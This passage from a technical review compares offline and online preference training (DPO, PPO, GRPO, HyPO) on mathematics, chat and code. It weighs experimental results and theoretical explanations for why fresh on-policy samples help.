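PPO's lead in reasoning may come partly from a change in how the model presents its work. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even without examples to imitate. If this explains the lead, training with DPO on pairs that favour written-out reasoning might give the same benefit offline.

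### The model's own responses or another model's

PPO and DPO differ in who wrote the responses, how old the responses are, what grades them, and the loss. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) isolates the first difference by using DPO in every run and changing only the source of the responses. One set of pairs used the responses supplied with UltraFeedback, which came from a pool of other models. For the other set, the model wrote its own responses to the same prompts before training, and a reward model chose the best and worst.

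They expected the model's own responses to help mainly on tasks with objectively right answers. To check, they sorted AlpacaEval 2's prompts into 16 categories and compared win rates on four of them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own responses instead of other models' changed the length-controlled win rates as follows:

| Type of prompt | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
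| Coding | +7.0 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

Across all prompts, these differences nearly cancelled out. The model reached 27.3% with its own responses and 27.9% with other models' responses. Li and Khashabi also grouped the answers by length and found that the advantage on mathematics and coding did not tend to grow as answers got longer.

The results for individual categories are quite uncertain. The 16 categories average about 50 prompts each, and a win rate of 27% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. Even with a prompt-by-prompt comparison, differences of 3 points are weak evidence. The mathematics score also measures a judge's preference rather than accuracy, so clearer explanations could raise it without more correct answers. Li and Khashabi also ran eight benchmarks with fixed scoring, but none tests mathematics on its own.

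### Two kinds of offline training

Li and Khashabi use "offline" differently from Lanchantin and colleagues, so the two papers' results do not conflict. In Li and Khashabi's experiment, both sets of responses existed before training began, so both runs are offline in Lanchantin and colleagues' sense. The two experiments address different questions, and Ivison and colleagues' comparison mixes those questions with others.

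| Comparison | What changes | Effect on mathematics or reasoning | Effect on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Khashabi, other models' responses to the model's own | who wrote the responses | +5.7 (win rate on mathematics prompts) | −2.9 and −3.3 (creative writing and recommendations) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline to online DPO | the age of the model's own responses, and on mathematics the reference model | +5.0 (Math500) | +29.9 (AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106) |
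| Ivison and colleagues, DPO to PPO | writer, age, grader and loss | +1.3 (reasoning) | +3.4 (AlpacaEval 2) |

All three results could be true at once. A model may learn mathematics better from its own solutions than from those of other models, while open-ended writing may benefit from other models' responses. Once the model is training on its own responses, keeping them up to date would help both tasks. If so, a static dataset such as UltraFeedback may hurt mathematics in particular because its responses come from other models, and it would limit the gains on both tasks because those responses never change.

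The first of these disadvantages has weaker support. Meng and colleagues trained two models on their own responses, and the models' GSM8K scores still fell with every loss function they tried. Geng and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 11 points using only other models' responses. Who wrote the responses evidently matters less than how the paired responses differ, or at least doesn't reliably outweigh it.

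A cleaner experiment would train one model on mathematics and chat, using responses from other models, the starting model or the current policy in separate runs. If the prompts, grader and loss stayed the same within each task, comparing the runs would show how much of the usual offline disadvantage comes from using another model's responses and how much from using responses sampled before training began.

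### Mixing the two sources

Since each source seemed to help with different prompts, Li and Khashabi tried drawing half of the responses from each while keeping the number of pairs the same. This gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. Mixing added about 6 points for Tülu-3-8B-SFT and 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the average of the two single-source runs. Other proportions did worse than an equal mix.

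The experiments tested whether more varied responses from the model alone would bring the same benefit. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for responses that differed from its earlier ones lowered it to 21.4%, while mixing in other models' responses gave 29.4%. The reward model also scored the mixed responses much higher than any of the deliberately varied responses, so the other models probably added quality as much as variety. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs before mixing improved the win rate again.

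He and colleagues found a similar advantage when they mixed the sources within each pair. For every prompt, they took four responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model they were training, and four from other models. Training on pairs with one response from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and one from another model scored 1.4 points higher on average than training on pairs from other models only, and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs from Tülu-3-8B-SFT only.

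Most of this improvement was in chat. When He and colleagues added mixed pairs to a recipe that already included several of their other improvements, the score on Arena-Hard rose from 35.4 to 36.8, and the score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 29.3 to 31.2. The score on their suite of reasoning tests rose only from 58.0 to 58.1. Mixing sources alone is therefore unlikely to raise weak mathematics scores much.

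It also matters which source supplies the better response. In the successful mixture, scores determined which response in each pair was chosen. He and colleagues also tried two runs in which one source always supplied the chosen response, again with half the responses from each source.

| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
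| Either source can be chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Own response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Other model's response always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

Always choosing the other model's response removed nearly all the benefit on the two chat benchmarks and lowered the score on LiveBench, which includes mathematics, reasoning and code, by 5 points. He and colleagues suggest that when one source is always preferred, the model can lower its loss by learning to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes it good. When the model's own responses are always rejected, every update also makes its usual way of writing less likely.

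This is an easy mistake to make, because developers often already have a stronger model's solutions and can pair them with their own model's failures. Training on these pairs can do harm even if every pair is correctly labelled. Developers whose scores fall after DPO can check for this by counting how often each source supplies the chosen response.

### How often to refresh, and what it costs

Training can get most of the benefit without being fully online. On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. On chat, refreshing every 10 steps captured 97% of the online gain on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4-1106 as the judge. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, refreshing every 10 steps captured only 67% of the gain, but refreshing every 5 steps captured 97%.

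A suitable interval probably depends on the number of prompts as well as the number of steps. Lanchantin and colleagues found that s = 100 was too unstable on chat with their settings. Their chat set was so small that 100 steps made more than three passes over it, while on mathematics 100 steps covered 6,400 problems, about 2.5% of the set. Training on a small set of prompts may therefore require refreshing the responses more often.

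Refreshing less often makes the work easier to organise, because separate machines can write all the responses for the next interval in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 to generate responses. They don't report how much time semi-online training saved, and the saving would depend on the software. Ivison and colleagues say that PPO takes much more compute than DPO, but they don't measure the difference either.

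Online DPO also uses less memory in each training step than GRPO, since it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues tried making DPO use every correct and wrong solution in the group, and separately tried adding the GRPO loss to it. Neither change made a substantial difference. Larger groups also had limited value for GRPO, whose Math500 score rose from 55.7 to 58.1 as the group grew from 4 to 8 responses, then fell to 57.6 with 12.

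Online training can fail in new ways, such as collapsing into very short responses. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found this more likely with a fixed reference model and faster training. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the verifier's labels favoured short solutions, and an unstable run could make them extremely short. Updating the reference model along with the copy of the model that writes responses reduced the risk. A falling average response length is therefore worth watching for, especially if accuracy on held-out problems also falls.

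DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. Increasing epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, reduced these failures. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus epsilon. When epsilon is tiny, even a negligible gradient can produce an update of normal size, so the model's weights keep changing when there is little left to learn. A larger epsilon makes these updates smaller but slows training, which a higher learning rate can offset.

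Online training on mathematics also made the policy's choice of each token much more predictable. The effect was milder on chat. A policy that always writes the same solution can't produce the mixture of right and wrong answers that further training needs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for less predictable choices but couldn't keep predictability stable.

### Training on both tasks

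Training online on chat alone badly hurt the model's performance in mathematics. The next table compares this run with a run on mathematics alone and with three ways of combining the tasks. All five used online DPO, and the chat scores come from the GPT-4o judge.

| Training prompts | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
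| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered the Math500 score by 12 points, even though the model trained on its own current responses throughout. The declines in mathematics that often follow preference finetuning on chat can therefore occur without offline training. A reward model that doesn't check correctness can cause a similar decline online. Some of the lost points may also be due to the format of the answers.

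Adding mathematics problems prevented the decline. The model trained on both tasks came within 1.4 points of the mathematics-only model on Math500 and scored slightly higher on chat than the chat-only model. Each batch contained both kinds of prompt. A verifier graded the mathematics, and the reward model graded the chat.

Mathematics training also seemed to improve chat performance. After the chat-only run, further training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.8 to 71.9. Lanchantin and colleagues think this is because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and code. The other combined runs are harder to interpret because they used 50,000 or 100,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, which could account for their higher chat scores.

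Training on mathematics last preserved the chat gains and most of the mathematics gains, while training on chat last left Math500 14 points below where it started. But the final chat stage also had a KL penalty ten times weaker than the final mathematics stage and a fixed reference model, so order may not be the only reason for the difference. The run that trained on both tasks together used the same weak penalty and fixed reference, and it kept nearly all of its mathematics gain. For a developer who needs both skills, keeping some verified problems in every batch looks safer than relying on the KL penalty to preserve what the model learned in an earlier stage.

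## Why fresh samples help, and on which tasks they should

Online runs usually score higher than offline runs on summaries and chat, even though their reward model is trained on the same fixed preference pairs and adds no new human judgement. The source of this advantage determines whether fresh samples should help mathematics more than chat.

### When offline and online training should agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base the puzzle on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory by which processing data can lose information but never add any. Fitting a reward model is a form of processing. They prove that under ideal conditions offline and online methods produce the same policy.

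The argument is simplest without a reference model. Any policy π defines a reward, log π(y|x), and a method like DPO chooses the policy whose reward best fits the preference pairs. Suppose the reward model can express exactly these rewards and no others. Fitting the reward model is then the same problem as fitting the policy, and it has the same solution, r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x). The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy that earns a high reward while keeping its responses as varied as possible, and the answer is

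$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

because the probabilities in π̂ already sum to 1. The detour through a reward model ends where it began. With a reference model, the same holds for DPO as long as the policy network can represent the best solution. The number of pairs and the responses they cover make no difference.

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. If the second assumption fails, either DPO or online training can do better. A reward model much cruder than the policy loses information from the pairs, so DPO should do better. If the policy is weaker than the reward model, online training has an advantage because it uses the policy's limited capacity on responses the policy generates, rather than on those in the dataset as DPO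 does.

Swamy and colleagues then matched the ideal conditions as closely as they could, using TL;DR and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, trained on the same pairs and had one extra layer. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The researchers then ran DPO on the new pairs with the same settings as offline. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online runs scored 10 to 12 points higher than the offline runs, and the gap stayed about the same when only a fraction of the human-labelled pairs were used.

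But these "online" runs sampled all their responses once, before training. By Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, a run that starts from the SFT model and trains on that model's samples is still offline. The 10-to-12-point gap therefore measures the effect of replacing the dataset's responses and human labels with the model's own responses and a reward model's labels, not the benefit of refreshing responses during training.

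Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses accounts for much of that gap. They built a new set of fixed pairs from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the SFT model, though GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, which may have helped the offline run. Refreshing the data by sampling a new batch from the trained DPO policy, then training on it, improved the win rate further.

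### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations in a setup that let them measure the "true" preferences exactly. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and used it in place of people, both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the final policies. The policies had 770 million parameters in most runs, as did the preference model that graded the online samples. The four datasets covered TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, but none was a mathematics dataset.

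The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance to improve and to exploit its grader's mistakes. On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the online runs reached a higher peak. The online runs' lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. The offline runs did worse even though they trained directly on the 11-billion-parameter model's labels, while the online runs had only a smaller model's imitation of those labels. The researchers also tuned the offline runs' settings more thoroughly.

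One possible explanation is that online training shows the policy a wider range of responses. To test this, every pair from an online run was saved, and a new policy was trained on the saved pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts from the same weights and takes the same steps. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training on most of the tasks.

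The shuffled and unshuffled runs differed in whether the policy was still likely to generate a response when it trained on it. They used identical responses and labels, so a lack of information can't explain the difference in their results. The IPO loss adjusts the relative probability of two responses. If the policy would generate either of them once in a billion samples, making one ten times as likely as the other has almost no direct effect on its output. Any benefit has to come from generalising to responses that it does generate.

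Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online training can match online training. On Chatbot Arena, even fully shuffled data came close to the online result.

Higher-quality responses didn't explain the benefit of fresh samples either. Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on pairs written by the final online policy. Although the online policy had a very high win rate, the offline policy barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help if both came from policies that had already moved far from the SFT model. Geng and colleagues' failed attempts to use pairs of responses from two much stronger models fit this pattern.

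Another experiment tested whether online training wins because a preference model judges responses more accurately than a policy does. A policy trained with IPO or DPO also ranks responses, by how much training has raised each one's probability. The preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But the offline policies that ranked more accurately didn't tend to write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, even though they ranked the fixed pairs slightly worse than chance.

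The gap also remained on two of three tasks when ordinary supervised finetuning on the better response in each pair replaced IPO. With that loss, though, training on shuffled data did about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that contrast two responses.

As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of three tasks. Present-day models are larger and far more capable, so they might depend less on the order in which they see responses, but the experiments don't show whether the trend continues.

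### Responses that the pairs don't cover

DPO only constrains the responses in its pairs, so probability can move to responses that nobody has judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a prompt that has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second.

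If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

It reaches its minimum whenever b is 0, whatever the value of a. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore reaches the minimum. PPO can't arrive at that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

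Real language models give every response some probability, which weakens the contrast. Suppose the reference model writes the third response once in a thousand samples, and β is 0.1. If a reward model overrates that response by 0.84, a policy trained against that reward model will also write it nine times as often as the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 0.84 corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons, so an error of this size is quite possible on a kind of response absent from the training pairs. Online training avoids the problem only if the reward model scores unfamiliar responses reasonably well.

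Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the three-response example lets DPO's implied rewards be arbitrarily wrong. They prove a stronger result, in which DPO fails even though its rewards are nearly correct for every response the reference model writes. Take three responses again, with the reference model covering only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates both of their rewards by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each becomes less likely than under the best policy by a factor of

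$$e^{-0.01/0.1} \approx 0.905$$

The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, so the policy gets the worst possible value on the objective that DPO is meant to optimise.

Online training can prevent this because it samples from the policy. The KL divergence averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires those samples. If the third response comes up in 9.5% of samples, the KL penalty rises immediately. An offline run never samples from the policy, so its loss doesn't show the problem.

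Song and colleagues express the difference between offline and online methods as two coverage conditions. Offline methods need global coverage, where no policy can produce any response more than a fixed number C times as often as the reference model does. Online methods need this bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Global coverage is nearly impossible to achieve with a small C, since the reference model would have to produce every conceivable response reasonably often.

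This led them to a hybrid method called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and uses fresh samples from the policy only to estimate the KL penalty. The fresh samples need no labels, so HyPO trains no reward model. They report that it beat DPO on TL;DR, with a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence, and also on chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. Some of the benefit of online training therefore comes from estimating the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, even when those samples are unlabelled.

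Swamy and colleagues, who include several of HyPO's inventors, argue that regularisation doesn't explain the whole benefit of fresh samples. They point out that adding the KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap to online methods, and that SimPO does well on chat benchmarks without a reference model. In their own experiments, offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation but reached different scores. This last argument is weaker than the others, because the DPO loss restrains the policy only on the responses it trains on, so changing the responses changes the restraint even if the formula stays the same.

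Moving probability to unseen responses can also help. If the best response isn't in the dataset, the policy can only reach it by making the recorded responses less likely. Song and colleagues argue that this is how DPO generalises when it works well, provided the network has learned which features make a response good. If it hasn't, the same shift makes poor responses more likely.

### When the best responses are rare

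Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the need for fresh samples depends on how likely the best responses are under the reference model. A fixed dataset contains plenty of these responses if the model already writes them often. If it hardly ever does, the policy has to reach them in stages, each requiring new samples.

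Gains can add up quickly across stages. Suppose shorter responses are always better, and the starting model's responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 30. The shortest of 25 samples has about 141 tokens on average. If training shifts the policy's average to 141 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the shortest of the next 25 has about 82. The starting model would write a response that short only about once in 24,000 samples, but two rounds of 25, with training in between, reach that length on average.

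Tajwar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. In one version, the shortest responses were best. In another, the best responses were those closest to the dataset's average length of 203, a length the reference model already produced often. A reward model learned each rule from preference pairs, and PPO then trained the policy. They varied how many responses the policy wrote at a time, from 64 to 256, but always updated it on 64. With batches of 256, the last 64 responses were therefore three updates old when the policy trained on them.

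Fresher samples clearly helped when the shortest responses were best, but made no significant difference when those of average length were best. In a third version, the researchers also truncated most of the responses in the preference pairs, so that the pairs no longer resembled the reference model's own writing. Fresh samples then had an even larger advantage in the reward model's score. They also helped in a more realistic test, where a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on general instructions against a reward model of human preferences.

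Training repeatedly on the same samples did less harm than training on old ones. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because its clipping ignores tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. If sampling takes too much compute, reusing recent responses a few times may be better than generating new ones less often.

Swamy and colleagues object to this account. When the policy moves towards rare responses, it leaves the region that the preference pairs cover, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Fresh samples then help only if the reward model generalises better to such text than an offline policy would. It isn't clear why it should, if both start from the same model and learn from the same pairs.

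### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their explanation is that judging responses can be simpler than producing good ones, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The degree to which judging is simpler is called the generation-verification gap. The reward model learns a simple reward function from the preference pairs. Online training then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

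It may seem that DPO should have the same advantage, since its policy also defines a reward. But a policy has to choose one token at a time. After the partial response s, the value of adding token a is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \,\text{beginning with}\, s,a} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

To give the first word of a summary the right probability, the policy has to account for every summary that could begin with it, while a reward model only has to score the finished text. The theorem's one-to-one match between rewards and policies still holds, but deriving a policy from its reward involves solving this planning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution directly from the preference pairs.

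Swamy and colleagues found signs of this difficulty. They trained reward models whose scores had to be sums of token log-probabilities, as a policy's are. These models ranked held-out pairs less accurately than ordinary reward models, and the rewards implied by DPO were even less accurate. When the researchers used each type to pick the best of many summaries, the more accurate types picked better ones. This is consistent with the finding that a policy's ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well it writes, because here the models only chose among summaries that another model had written.

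Further experiments tested whether judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. Tripling the number of posts used for online training barely changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the extra training.

If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first asked for two-word summaries, which leave very little to plan after the first word. A round of online DPO on top of the offline policy then added at most about 1 point to the win rate. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many of a human summary's words appear in the model's summary in the same order. A grader would need to know the human summary of each post, and a model that knew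 it could write it. Online DPO added nothing, though the policy could still improve, since another pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

The two later tests added an online round to a policy that had already trained offline, so the fair comparison is with the same extra round on ordinary summaries, which did clearly improve the win rate. The gap of 10 to 12 points on ordinary summaries isn't directly comparable, because it is between online and offline runs that both started from the SFT model.

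Other explanations fit the two tests. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of the possibilities, and the coverage argument also predicts a small benefit from fresh samples. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary is bound to grade poorly, so online training should help little. A more telling experiment would hold response length and grader accuracy constant and vary only how complicated the grading rule is.

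### Code as the nearest case to mathematics

A program can grade code by running test cases, much as it can grade answers in mathematics. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on code. They tried PPO, DPO on fixed pairs, and iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses before each round of training.

The table shows a held-out reward model's score for dialogue and the percentage of problems solved for code. On APPS, the model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContest, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit 10 of them after checking them against the public tests.

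| Task | SFT model | DPO, fixed pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (Anthropic's data) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, interview | 10.1 | – | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| APPS, competition | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContest | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On dialogue, generating new responses closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. New responses had a similar effect on a safety dataset. After four rounds of iterative DPO, 99.9% of responses were safe, compared with 71.8% when DPO started from the same model but trained on fixed pairs. However, iterative DPO's responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

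On code, iterative DPO scored below the SFT model on every benchmark in the table, even though it trained on new responses and the test cases made its labels nearly perfect. DPO on fixed pairs solved no CodeContest problems and produced meaningless snippets.

Contrastive losses can work on verifiable tasks, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed as well as GRPO in mathematics. A difference in the pairs may explain why this conflicts with Xu, Fu and colleagues' results on APPS. When their model failed to write a correct program in five attempts, as it often did, they used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen response. In those pairs, only the rejected program came from the model, and the same arrangement removed nearly all the benefit in He and colleagues' chat experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems for which the model produced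 no correct attempt.

Training settings also mattered far more on code than on dialogue. With a small batch and without normalised advantages, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. Three changes to the settings raised this to 44.4%, but moved the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718. A poor online run on a verifiable task is therefore weak evidence against online training until someone has tried a larger batch.

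### What each explanation predicts

All these explanations can be partly right, but they make different predictions about where fresh samples should help most.

| Why fresh samples help | Summaries and chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learns most from responses it currently writes | more, the further training moves the policy | the same |
| Sampling reveals responses that the pairs don't cover | less, if the pairs are varied | more, since long solutions leave more uncovered |
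| The best responses are rare at first | more, if the grader rewards unusual responses | little on easy problems, a lot on hard ones |
| Judging is simpler to learn than writing | more, since small reward models judge well | less with a learned reward model, more with a verifier |

Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison matches these predictions most closely. Switching from offline to online DPO added far more points on chat than on mathematics, though offline DPO had already produced a roughly similar share of the total gain on each.

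The first explanation fits reasonably well. The KL penalty was weaker on chat, so the policy could move further and its old responses would become outdated sooner. That may be one reason chat training needed fresh samples more often.

If coverage explains why fresh samples help, they should help more on mathematics. These runs don't show that, but they aren't a strong test, because even the offline runs trained on the starting model's own responses. Coverage should matter more when the preference pairs come from other models, and Li and Khashabi's results on mathematics prompts weakly support this.

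If fresh samples help because the best responses are rare, Math500 should benefit little, since the starting model already solved almost half of its problems. In chat, the responses that a reward model scores highest may be much longer or more detailed than those the model usually writes, which would explain why fresh samples helped more there.

The same explanation predicts that fresh samples should matter more for harder mathematics, but the results are less clear. On Lanchantin and colleagues' three mathematics tests, the share of the online gain that offline training captured didn't fall steadily as the problems got harder. On APPS, PPO improved the SFT model's log-odds by 0.24 on introductory problems, 0.67 on interview problems and 0.90 on competition problems. The larger gains on harder problems fit the prediction, but they can't be attributed to fresh samples without a sound offline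 run on the same problems.

The predictions from the generation-verification gap depend on the grader. By Swamy and colleagues' test, a task is simple to judge if a small reward model judges it as well as a large one. Ivison and colleagues' small reward model almost matched their large one on chat but not on GSM8K. Judging mathematics therefore seems harder to learn, so online training with a learned reward model should help chat more than mathematics. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPO fits this prediction, though the two methods differed in more than the age of the responses they trained on.

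Using a verifier reverses the prediction, because checking a final number against the right answer is much easier than solving the problem. It also removes the original puzzle, because labels based on known answers add information that the old pairs lack. On this reasoning, mathematics with a verifier should gain more from fresh samples than chat with a reward model, but Lanchantin and colleagues' results don't show this.

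### Moving the tests to mathematics

The decisive tests of these explanations (the shuffled-data experiment, the two-word summaries and the ROUGE-L reward) used summarisation and chat tasks, so applying their results to mathematics is an extrapolation. Code provides some evidence from a verifiable task, but that comparison changed the loss and the source of the chosen responses as well as their age.

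Researchers could easily repeat the shuffling experiment on mathematics by saving every pair from an online DPO run on verified problems, then training a second copy of the starting model on the same pairs in random order. If the second copy matched the online run, the benefit would come from the new solutions and their labels, which a developer could store and reuse. If it only matched the offline score, the model would need to train on each solution while it was still likely to write it, and no fixed dataset could replace online training.

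A second experiment could group the training problems by how often the starting model solves them and compare offline with online training within each group. Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that the difference should be small on problems the model usually solves and grow as correct solutions become rarer, up to the point where the model finds none.

Testing HyPO on mathematics would help separate coverage from the other explanations. HyPO doesn't grade its fresh samples for correctness, so any improvement over DPO would have to come from keeping the policy close to the reference model. If HyPO closed most of the 5-point gap between offline and online DPO on Math500, developers could get most of online DPO's benefit without grading any new solutions.
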